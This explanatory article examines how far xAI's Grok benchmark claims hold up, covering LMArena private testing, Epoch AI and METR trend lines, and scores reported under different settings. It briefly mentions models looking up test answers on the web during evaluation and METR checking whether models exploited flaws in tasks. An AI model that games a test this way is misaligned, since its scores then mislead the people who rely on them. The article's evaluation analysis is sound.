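Because the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are public, a model with web search may also find a page that discusses the exact question and copy the answer. When Epoch AI tested Heavy on xAI's site, the model searched the web so readily that it often found write-ups of problems it was meant to solve unaided. Those were mathematics problems, so this does not show that Grok 4 looked up answers to Humanity's Last Exam. Checking that would require reading the model's search records or blocking pages that contain the questions.

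Without an API, rerunning Heavy on the exam would also have been slow. xAI's launch post shows the model thinking for ten minutes about one request. At that pace, 2,500 questions asked one after another would take about seventeen days. xAI suggested to Epoch AI that a tester could approximate Heavy by asking the ordinary Grok 4 the same question several times and looking at the best solution. This would tend to overstate Heavy's score if the tester used the answer key to pick the best solution, since Heavy has to choose without knowing which answer is right.

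In the days after the launch, Scientific American found that xAI's results were not yet on the exam's own leaderboard. It could not tell whether xAI had not submitted them or the organisers were still reviewing them.

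## User votes, combined indexes and the trend lines built on them

Grok 3's launch rating of 1402 came from votes by LMArena visitors, so xAI had no control over the scoring, though it did choose which versions of its model the visitors saw. Companies can test unreleased models on the site under code names, as xAI did with "chocolate", and critics argue that this lets them pick a flattering result.

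Ratings on the site are often close together, so a small distortion can change a model's rank. Voters prefer a model with a ten-point lead only 51.4% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) notes that Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 both reached first place on 4 March 2025, two weeks after Grok 3's launch. Futurism's *Leaderboard of Legends* reported that Grok 4 was third overall and contrasted this with Musk's claim that it was the smartest AI in the world.

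### Testing several versions and publishing one

Singh and colleagues collected records of about two million contests on LMArena, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the site. They found that some companies had tested many private versions at once and did not have to publish the ratings of those they dropped. By their count, Meta tested 27 private versions between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten.

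Submitting several versions of a model and publishing only the highest rating can inflate the result. Suppose a company has four versions, all with a true rating of 1400, and luck in the voting makes each score either 1390 or 1410 with equal probability. If the company submits one version, its rating will average 1400. If it submits all four and publishes only the highest, it gets 1410 unless all four score low, which happens one time in sixteen. The published rating then averages almost 1409, although the model is no better.

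How much a company gains depends on how widely the measured ratings vary. The summary of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten versions, but the main text gives about 50 points for twenty. Arena (formerly LMArena) objected that the simulated spread was arbitrary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in.

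A rough calculation supports the smaller figure. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error of a rating is about 6 points. The top scorer among 50 equally good versions would then be rated about 14 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real site. They submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena correctly replied that this difference was within the margin of error, about 20 points for each rating. But that doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only the higher rating takes advantage of that error.

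Two versions of a larger Cohere model got 1059 and 1097. Part of that gap probably reflects a real difference in how much LMArena's visitors liked them, which new votes would not remove. Arena considers it a good thing if the site helps companies find their best model, but the version visitors like best may not be the best at anything else.

xAI does not seem to have been a heavy user of private testing. Singh and colleagues named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon as the main beneficiaries. Arena said that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for "labs like xAI/OpenAI", which would put xAI at roughly three to five. If those versions were equally good and had 3,000 votes each, choosing the best would add 5 to 7 points by luck, or about one percentage point in the expected win rate. Luck of that kind therefore probably explains little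 of the 1402.

The other main complaint was that some companies' models appeared more often than others. On its busiest day in the sample, one xAI model took part in 22% of contests, compared with 34% for Google and OpenAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Appearing more often makes a rating more precise but does not in itself raise it. Critics worry that each contest also gives the company a real user's request, which it can use for training.

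Singh and colleagues tested how much such data could help by increasing its share of a small model's training examples from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. Neither side presented evidence that xAI had trained on this data.

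Arena said its policy on pre-release testing had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It also promised to mark a model's rating as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release, but only if more than ten models had been in pre-release testing at the same time. According to Arena, xAI had tested three to five versions, so this rule would not have applied.

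Business Insider reported in July 2025 that contractors had worked on raising Grok's position on WebDev Arena, LMArena's coding leaderboard, where visitors choose between two models' web applications. AI CERTs, which sells courses on AI, wrote that the contractors worked through Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, and that LMArena's chief executive described the practice as normal model development.

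If the account is right, xAI was training Grok for a test, which is different from using leaked answers. Contractors who teach a model to build web pages that people prefer may well improve the pages it builds for customers. But a higher rank on that leaderboard would then be weaker evidence that Grok had improved at other kinds of programming.

### Was Grok 4 better at exams than in use?

Some reviewers made the broader charge that xAI had concentrated Grok 4's training on problems that look like exam questions, so the model's scores exaggerated how useful it was. Lambert (2025), in *xAI's Grok 4*, called it "a bit benchmaxxed and overcooked", meaning that its training had focused too much on benchmark scores. He also called it a major technical achievement.

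On Yupp, a competitor of LMArena that also asks users to compare answers, Grok 4 ranked 66th, below Grok 3, after about 6,000 uses. Yupp attributed the low ranking to slow answers, but speed cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.5 was also very slow and had the highest score on the site.

Style is another possible reason. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, on Scale AI's own voting leaderboard, found that users strongly preferred certain answer lengths and formats. It also found that models that reasoned for longer did not consistently beat versions that answered at once. A model like Grok 4, which always reasons before it answers, may gain little from its main strength when people ask everyday questions.

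Who votes may matter too. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reported that other platforms attract mostly technology enthusiasts, whereas Scale AI uses contributors in more than 100 countries. Yupp and LMArena may also have had different kinds of visitors, but it is unclear whether this could explain the difference between 66th place and third.

That difference makes Yupp's ranking weak evidence by itself. If Grok 4 had been good only at exams, it should have done badly on LMArena as well. Results on other tests of practical work were mixed. Grok 4 came fourth on a coding leaderboard from Aider, a programming tool, behind o3-pro, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It came first on Deep Research Bench, which tests web research.

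Lambert's own trials were just as uneven. He asked several systems to list two years of his articles by topic, and Grok 4 found far more of the correct links than OpenAI's Deep Research tool. When he asked for a ranking of railway stations by their distance from a McDonald's, Grok 4 gave up, while o3 attempted a plausible answer. He concluded that Grok 4 was excellent at some kinds of information retrieval but failed at simple things its rivals could do.

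Grok 4's best independent result was on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Notebookcheck quotes scores of 73 for Grok 4, 70 for both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 68 for DeepSeek R1 and 64 for Claude 4 Opus. Artificial Analysis ran the tests itself, so xAI could not have gained this lead by misreporting scores or choosing a favourable setting.

The result does not refute the charge about exams, though, because an index made up largely of exam questions will favour a model that is good at them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now classes AIME 2025, GPQA, LiveCodeBench and the full Humanity's Last Exam as legacy tests. The current index gives much more weight to office work and longer programming tasks.

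### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, which evaluated Grok 4's mathematics, also publishes a combined index that people use to follow AI progress over several years. The difficulty with a long trend line is that models soon get nearly everything right on an old test, and new models often take different tests from old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. It assumes that a model's score on a test follows the curve

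score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the method.

Suppose model A scores 90% on one test and 50% on another. Model B takes only the first test and scores 50%, and model C takes only the second and also scores 50%. A's results show that the second test is harder, so if both tests have the same slope, the method puts C level with A, and B below them. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

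According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index uses 59 tests. Epoch AI runs 13 of them itself and takes results for another 32 from outside leaderboards. It uses developers' own figures only for the other 14, most of which are older tests. Scores for Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2 come from outside leaderboards, and the index does not include AIME 2025 or the USAMO, so xAI's own launch figures on these four tests do not count. Arena ratings do not count either, because the method needs scores between 0% and 100%.

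| Model | Release date used by Epoch AI | ECI | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9–143.8 |
| OpenAI o3-mini (high) | 31 January 2025 | 141.0 | 135.7–142.8 |
| Grok 3 | 9 April 2025 | 138.7 | 134.5–140.6 |
| Grok 3 mini | 9 April 2025 | 140.7 | 137.3–142.8 |
| OpenAI o3 (high) | 16 April 2025 | 146.8 | 143.9–148.9 |
| OpenAI o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 148.8 | 146.9–153.7 |
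| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 147.4 | 144.6–150.0 |

These figures come from the data published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. A separate page, Epoch AI's *Grok 3*, gives the model 138 points and ranks it sixth of 102 models at its release. The rank is low partly because Epoch AI uses a release date of 9 April instead of the February launch. But o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were all available before February and have slightly higher estimates than Grok 3.

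Sixth place does not fairly test xAI's launch claim, however, because Epoch AI's entry is probably for the ordinary Grok 3. The entry lists 68% on the science test GPQA, whereas Grok 3 (Think) scored 80.2% with single answers. Grok 3 mini is easier to compare. It is within half a point of o3-mini-high on the index, which fits the earlier evidence that the two were about equally good at contest mathematics.

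Grok 4 ranked second at its release, behind o3-pro. In Epoch AI's later estimates it has 147.1 points, the same as o3, which OpenAI had released twelve weeks earlier. The uncertainty ranges of Grok 4 and o3-pro overlap, so the index does not rule out that Grok 4 was the best model available, but it does not support the idea that Grok 4 was far ahead.

### What this does to a trend line

Neither Grok model affected Epoch AI's line for the best available models. The record-setting models up to o3-pro all came from OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Grok 4 trails o3-pro by about five weeks of progress. The uncertainty range for Grok 4's score covers more than four months of progress, so the index cannot be used to date a model's abilities very precisely.

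A trend line plotted from launch figures for a single test could look very different depending on which figures are used. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 21.6% without tools. Adding Grok 4's 25.4% in the same setting gives a rise of about four points. Adding Grok 4 Heavy's 44.4% with tools instead gives a rise of about 23 points, most of which would come from the change of setting.

The ECI also has weaknesses. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can train towards particular benchmarks, in which case the index will overestimate their models. The index also uses each model's highest score across settings such as reasoning effort, so it measures a model's best performance rather than its performance at a typical price. Independent tests can also contain mistakes. Epoch AI found an error rate of 43% in the three easier tiers of the first version of FrontierMath and 40% in the hardest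 tier, so it now adjusts scores from that version. Such errors make every model's score too low, but they probably affect the rankings less, because all the models faced the same faulty problems.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes another widely used trend line. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a task can take a human expert before a model's chance of completing it falls to 50%. The tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR normally runs each task six times and checks whether the model scored by exploiting a flaw in the task. It added Grok 4 on 20 July 2025, eleven days after the launch. As with the ECI, anyone using this line relies on METR's measurements, not xAI's.

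### Other companies' scores and xAI's later models

The best-known gap between a company's score and an independent result is for OpenAI's o3. In December 2024, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that o3 could solve over 25% of FrontierMath with "aggressive test-time compute settings". After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI ran the test and got about 10%. OpenAI attributed the difference to tuning the released version for speed, according to Gülen (2025) in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*.

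This gap is much larger than any that outsiders found for the ordinary Grok 4, whose scores from xAI and Artificial Analysis on Humanity's Last Exam without tools were only about one point apart. The gap arose because OpenAI announced a score for a model and setting that customers could not yet use, whereas the dispute over Grok 3's chart arose because xAI compared two available models under different settings. In both cases, the published score could be accurate and still mislead readers about the product.

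OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath and, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, commissioned the 300 problems at its core. Epoch AI still published a result well below OpenAI's figure. A few well-known cases cannot show how large such gaps usually are, because journalists are more likely to write about large ones. Epoch AI has called for better systems for comparing benchmark scores on equal terms.

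xAI was more open about settings when it released Grok 4.6 in August 2026. Owen (2026), in *Grok 4.6 Scores 26% and 88% on the Same Benchmark Line*, examined the model card, the document in which the company describes the model and its test results. It shows Grok at "high" reasoning effort beside rivals at "max", and says so in footnotes. If anything, this puts Grok at a disadvantage, the reverse of the Grok 3 chart. The effect may be small, since on one coding test Grok 4.6 scored 69.9% at high effort and 70.8% at the next level up. The programming company Cursor ran that test, and xAI had used data from Cursor's product to train the model, which the card also discloses.

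On the card, Grok 4.6 scored 26.0% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, behind Claude Opus 5 at 43.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 34.6%. Many people instead quoted a score of about 88%, which Artificial Analysis had measured on version 2.1 of the test. Both scores are correct, but the two versions contain different tasks.

Combined indexes have the same problem. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026), which uses xAI's newer name, gives Grok 4.6 a score of 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Claude Fable 5 at 62 and Claude Opus 5 at 63. Grok 4 had scored 73 on the Intelligence Index a year earlier. Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in the meantime, so a line through the two published scores would make Grok appear to have gotten worse.
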